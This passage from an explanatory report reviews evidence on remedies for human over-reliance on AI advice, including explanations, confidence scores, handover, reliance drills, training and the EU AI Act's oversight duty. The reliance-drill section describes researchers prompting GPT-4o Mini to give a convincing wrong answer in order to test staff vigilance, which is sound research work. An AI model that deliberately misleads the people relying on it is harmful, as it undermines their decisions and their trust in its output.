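Employees can also reject good advice for bad reasons. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using data from 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. New employees stayed about 15% longer once the companies used the test, but the more often managers overruled it, the sooner their hires tended to leave. Managers' use of overrides was not randomised, so some of the difference may reflect vacancies that were harder to fill. Still, the pattern suggests that many managers trusted their own impressions too much.

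Mandatory rules can help in sepsis care too. New York began requiring hospitals to follow sepsis protocols and report their results in 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis. In 2019 Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared the state with four others, using about a million hospital admissions. The death rate among sepsis patients fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. After adjusting for differences between patients and for existing trends, the researchers estimated that New York's death rate ended up 3.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without the rules.

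Seymour and colleagues (2017) used New York's reports on 49,331 patients to examine parts of the treatment separately. Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with about 4% higher odds of death. They found no clear link between deaths and delays in completing the first large dose of fluids, the part of the protocol that Hart refused to carry out. Doctors may give fluids fastest to the sickest patients, however, which could hide a benefit. The results suggest that a hospital could insist on giving antibiotics quickly and leave more room for judgement about fluids.

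In both examples, researchers could judge the rule by evidence other than the output it enforced. The companies knew how long employees stayed, whatever the test had predicted, and New York knew which patients had died. The Post Office, by contrast, often had no evidence that money was missing except Horizon's figure. With nH Predict, the estimate could affect how long a patient stayed, so the length of the stay may not have been an independent test of the estimate.

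It also matters whether the person knows something that the system does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula may predict very well whether a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Meehl generally favoured formulas over expert judgement, and later research suggests that people see such exceptions too often. The hiring managers may have treated a good interview as an exception of this kind.

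Hart's patient had a dialysis catheter, which anyone could check by looking at her. The bug that Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed in 2010 was also a specific, checkable reason to doubt the output. A nurse's feeling that something is wrong with a patient is harder to check, though it may be just as accurate. The BioButton pilot made it possible to compare nurses' judgement with the sensor, because the sensor ran alongside their ordinary monitoring. Beebe says that among the sickest patients, the nurses noticed trouble much sooner than the sensor did.

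## Tests of remedies

Few remedies for over-reliance have been tested even as much as the BioButton sensor was at UC Davis. A fair test compares people who use an AI with the remedy to people who use the same AI without it. It counts how often people reject correct advice and follow wrong advice.

Tests need to count both the AI errors people correct and the right answers they spoil, because most advice from a good system is right. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and accepting a wrong answer does about as much harm as rejecting a right one. A remedy that leads people to correct an extra 18% of the AI's errors then gains nothing if they also spoil an extra 2% of its right answers. A remedy therefore has to make people much more suspicious of the AI's wrong answers than of its right ones.

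### Explanations

Earlier experiments often found that explaining an AI's answer did not help people reject it when it was wrong, even though the explanation should show them the bad reasoning. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021), for example, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

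Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to check than the highlighted words or lists of factors in many earlier studies. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

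| | Diagnosis only | Five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| How often they followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| How often they followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

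The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases by whether the explanation itself was correct. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors. The last row supports this in comparison with the list of five, but not with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the bare diagnosis, and did better mainly because they followed more correct ones.

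GPT-4 also got one more case right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which may explain part of the difference. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled for whether the model was right. It disappeared when they kept only cases on which the model did equally well in every format, but this also removed the cases where its help could matter most. The figures on wrong advice come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format.

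The clearest practical result is that radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed wrong advice most often. This format might seem the safest, since doctors are trained to consider several possibilities, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else.

Explanations are easy to produce but take time to read. The step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain output. Explanations also may not describe how the model reached its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, mentions two in which adding explanations or integrating the AI more closely into people's work hardly changed how much they relied on it.

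### Confidence scores and handover

A confidence score should tell people which answers to check. It has to be accurate on average and also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If an AI is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every answer, its scores are accurate on average but don't help people choose which answers to check.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person can find a better one. In the eye-tracking study of mammogram readers described earlier, low scores may have helped readers dismiss false flags, but a low score on an image that contains a cancer could falsely reassure them.

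Recent medical studies recommend confidence displays more often than they test them. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) examined doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet. When doctors wrongly changed their minds to agree with the AI, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's prediction was often unstable. A warning might have helped at those moments, but the study did not test one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI system's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was not. After this result, the developers plan to display the system's certainty.

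Handover goes further by withholding the AI's answer when the AI is unsure, so that a person decides alone. This assumes that people then work as well as they would have if the AI had never existed.

Researchers tested that assumption with 259 clinicians who were treating simulated cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. They randomly assigned the clinicians to an AI that showed its wrong predictions or one that withheld them. Clinicians chose the right treatment 55% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions and 62% of the time when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the AI withheld its prediction, clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did with no AI. This increase occurred only among clinicians who were new to AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that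 nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error caused by the safeguard.

The experiment also gave handover an advantage, because the researchers withheld exactly the predictions they knew to be wrong, whereas a working system has to guess which ones are wrong. If an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and hands over 20 cases that include 8 of its errors, only 2 of the 80 answers it still shows are wrong, or 2.5%. In the effort model described earlier, people stopped checking when the error rate fell below 3%. Handover could therefore reduce the number of errors people see but make the remaining ones harder to catch, and those are errors about which the AI was confident.

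An organisation that adopts handover needs staff who can handle a steady stream of difficult cases. The AI should also display a clear message when it has not assessed a case, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for an all-clear.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose substitutes for ingredients high in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, so that it couldn't shape how they first looked at the case. Others had to wait for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

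Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If employers let staff choose their own settings, those who need the remedy most might therefore turn it off.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied how 19 veterinary radiologists used AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing it agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower overall, which weakens the most common practical objection, that deciding first takes more time.

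In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists judged each case before seeing the AI's answer. The results show that people can reject a lot of good advice once they have made up their minds.

| First answer and AI's answer | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer in 139 (10%) |
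| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 (86%) |

Participants gained 139 right answers and lost 82, a net gain of 57. If they had adopted the AI's answer in all these cases, the net gain would have been 815. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it does not show how much of the participants' reluctance to adopt that answer came from answering first themselves. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research on diagnosis in which suggestions helped doctors considerably before they had formed a hypothesis but hardly at all afterwards.

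*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports that when radiology residents took a second look at images with AI, they changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. Nobody took a second look without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the image twice.

Deciding first therefore suits work in which the AI is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful. With a very accurate AI, the same procedure may cause more errors than it prevents.

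A variation is to interrupt radiologists only when they and the AI seriously disagree. In the large German study of breast screening mentioned earlier, the software raised an alert if a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal and the AI considered it highly suspicious. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) report about 4,000 alerts among roughly 260,000 women. Radiologists accepted about 1,100 of the alerts, and about 200 of those women turned out to have cancer. A second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. The radiologists could also see in advance which images the AI considered normal, so they did not judge those independently. Still, the alert added work in fewer than 2% of cases, far less than asking radiologists to reconsider every image.

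### Training

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to introduce. The trial of physicians trained in AI in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

Two older experiments included an untrained comparison group. In one, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) taught some participants in a flight simulation study about automation bias. These participants followed fewer wrong recommendations (commission errors) than untrained participants, but missed just as many problems that the system failed to flag (omission errors). This makes sense, because knowing about automation bias can lead someone to question a recommendation, but doesn't alert them to a problem the system has missed.

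Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants experience failures of an automated aid during training, instead of only warning them that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to rule out complacency. Experiencing failures may teach people more than being warned about them, but the study was small and does not show how long the effect lasts. Dietvorst's work on forecasting suggests that people who see an algorithm fail may also start to reject its good advice.

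Green cites findings that training does not eliminate automation bias, and both experiments are consistent with this. Sánchez reports that attempts to correct doctors' mental biases have had inconsistent results, partly because many diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge. A course on automation bias can't help someone who does not know enough medicine to recognise the AI's mistake. The strongest test would randomly assign staff to ordinary training, training that includes the AI's real failures, or no training, then measure how they respond to right and wrong advice several months later.

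### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations run reliance drills, in which they secretly put mistakes into an AI's output during ordinary work and see whether staff notice. The mistakes should be ones that staff would have avoided without AI, because a drill is meant to detect over-reliance, not a lack of knowledge.

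The procedure has five steps. Investigators first choose a mistake to put in the AI's output, which must matter but not be too obvious. They then assess the risk and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a separate test. After running it, they find and correct any harm it caused. Finally, they address any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to a course or a change in how the organisation makes decisions. To produce the mistake, investigators can edit the output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead. Hunter and colleagues got GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it normally answered correctly.

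A drill in a hospital could injure a patient if nobody steps in. Hunter and colleagues suggest not running drills during emergencies and perhaps letting doctors suspend them. They would never run a drill in live nuclear command and control. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to distrust good advice or push them to use AI tools their employer does not monitor.

Hunter and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients. No published trial appears to show that drills reduce over-reliance at work. The closest test is probably Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, described earlier, which measured vigilance but did not try to improve it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, but this tests how well screeners search, not how much they rely on an AI.

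Hunter and colleagues compare drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their staff. The evidence on such emails is discouraging. In an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a health organisation, Ho and colleagues (2025) found that employees who received training after falling for a fake email did only slightly better on later ones than employees who received none.

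Drills might still work in another way, by making mistakes common enough to be worth checking for. In the effort model, people stopped checking an AI that was wrong 2% of the time because they so rarely found anything. If an employer plants mistakes in another 2% of outputs, and staff care as much about missing those as about missing real ones, the total rises above the 3% at which checking is worth the effort. People would then catch more of the real errors too. This is the model's prediction, and a trial could test it.

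A single drill can mislead an employer about individuals. Suppose a department has 80 careful people, who each catch 80% of planted errors, and 20 careless people, who each catch 40%. If each person is given one planted error, about 16 careful people and 12 careless people will miss it, so most of those the drill flags will be careful. The same results give a reasonable estimate of the share of errors the whole department catches, which managers need before they count its checks as a safeguard. Joint Activity Testing, described earlier, can provide a similar estimate before an organisation buys the AI.

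### Practice without the AI

Drills test whether people notice errors while the AI is running. Regular practice without the AI should preserve the skills they need when it is not running.

Aviation has the longest experience of trying to preserve skills that automation can erode. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that constant use of automation does not reinforce pilots' manual skills. It encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, such as when workload was low, but did not require a fixed number of hours. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually, so nobody could tell whether the advice had changed anything.

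The research on pilots described earlier is indirect evidence that practice helps, since pilots who had flown more recently flew more accurately. It also suggests that practice has to cover the mental tasks of manual flight as well as handling the controls. For example, an airline could have pilots navigate in a simulator without the map display, as well as fly a clear-weather approach by hand.

The colonoscopy studies do not clearly show whether alternating between AI and unassisted work protects doctors' skills. Doctors alternated in both the Polish study and the three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, but the results conflict, and neither study randomly assigned doctors to different amounts of unassisted practice.

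Practising on real patients without AI also means missing more adenomas, if the AI works. AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points in the pooled trials mentioned earlier, and by 14 in a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes. If doctors switched it off for one examination in ten, they would miss an adenoma in about 8 to 14 more patients out of every 1,000. Practising on recorded cases would avoid this, although it takes time away from patients and may not teach doctors to handle the camera.

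Sánchez recommends measuring how well clinicians perform with and without AI. An individual doctor's ordinary patients do not provide enough data for this. Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 23% with reasonable certainty would take about 1,200 examinations before the change and 1,200 after it. Testing the doctor on a set of recorded cases could reveal a problem much sooner, because every case would either contain something to find or be known to contain nothing.

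### Human oversight as a legal duty

Regulators can require some of these remedies. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to

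- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

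None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. For systems in sensitive areas such as employment and education, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which National Law Review says include medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations now only have to take measures that support staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

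Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They object that it makes the developer responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias also depends on people's motivation and how their employer organises their work. For example, a developer who puts a warning on the screen still can't give a nurse more time. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the person would have decided without it. They suggest that the Act's forthcoming technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

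Making people aware of automation bias is also a modest goal, since teaching them about it left omission errors unchanged in the flight experiment. Article 14 does not name under-reliance, which caused far more errors than over-reliance in Berger and colleagues' data.

Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. An agency that could not otherwise defend an algorithm can point to the official who signs off each decision. Verfassungsblog (2025) raises a similar concern about EU law, where human involvement may provide the appearance of oversight without the substance.

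Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports their proposed form of human oversight. Agencies could not use the algorithm until the public had been able to review and approve these justifications. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation instead of the person overseeing the algorithm. MASAI shows that such evidence can be obtained, since it tested the software and the new reading procedure together.

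Defenders of oversight rules reply that Article 14 of the EU AI Act directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. They argue that a developer therefore cannot legally use a human check to excuse a bad system. They also note that the Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which regulators could interpret as requiring evidence that oversight works, though it is unknown whether they will.

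People can also do some kinds of oversight much better than others. Green's evidence is strongest against asking someone to approve a stream of individual outputs. A person who reviews a decision after a complaint has more time and may have new information. For example, most of the UnitedHealth refusals that patients appealed were reversed, though very few patients appealed.

Oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to explain the decision and be answerable for it. But this supports Green's concern as much as it counters it, because an official who lacks the time or authority to disagree with the software cannot take meaningful responsibility for its decisions.

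Green's proposal has not had a proper test either. Public review could become another formality, and a requirement for strong evidence could delay useful systems. Agencies might find it easier to keep an existing human process that makes more mistakes but needs no justification. A fair version of the rule would compare the algorithm with that process instead of expecting it to make no mistakes.

### How the remedies compare

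Several of the best-supported remedies are wholly or partly technical. Explanations, handover and deciding first all depend on changes to what the software shows and when. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, which combined accurate software with a new division of work. Organisational remedies such as drills and unassisted practice have weaker support, but researchers have tested them less. Showing half of a group of volunteers a different screen is much easier than changing the rules in half of a hospital's wards. Technical remedies can also go untested. For example, no published comparison shows whether drivers became more attentive after Tesla's Autopilot update.

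| Remedy | Who must act | Strength of the evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work by AI score, as in MASAI | Developer and employer | Strong: a large randomised trial, but with only one AI system | Both |
| Step-by-step explanations | Developer | Moderate for overall accuracy, weak for catching errors | Technical |
| Confidence scores | Developer | Weak: better-adjusted trust, but no clear gain in accuracy | Technical |
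| Handing over doubtful cases | Developer and employer | Mixed: a possible gain in accuracy, but more untreated patients | Both |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Developer and employer | Moderate for reducing over-reliance, but it can increase under-reliance | Both |
| Alerts only when person and AI disagree | Developer and employer | Promising: a large study in ordinary use, without random assignment | Both |
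| Training about automation bias | Employer | Weak to moderate: small experiments, with little effect on omission errors | Organisational |
| Reliance drills | Employer, with the developer's help | Untested as a remedy | Organisational |
| Scheduled practice without AI | Employer and regulator | Indirect: recent practice predicts pilots' skill | Organisational |
| Software that warns inattentive drivers | Developer and regulator | Unknown for Tesla's update | Technical |
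| Article 14's oversight duty | Regulator, developer and employer | None yet, because it does not apply until December 2027 | Both |
| Evidence and public approval before use | Regulator and public agency | Untested | Organisational |
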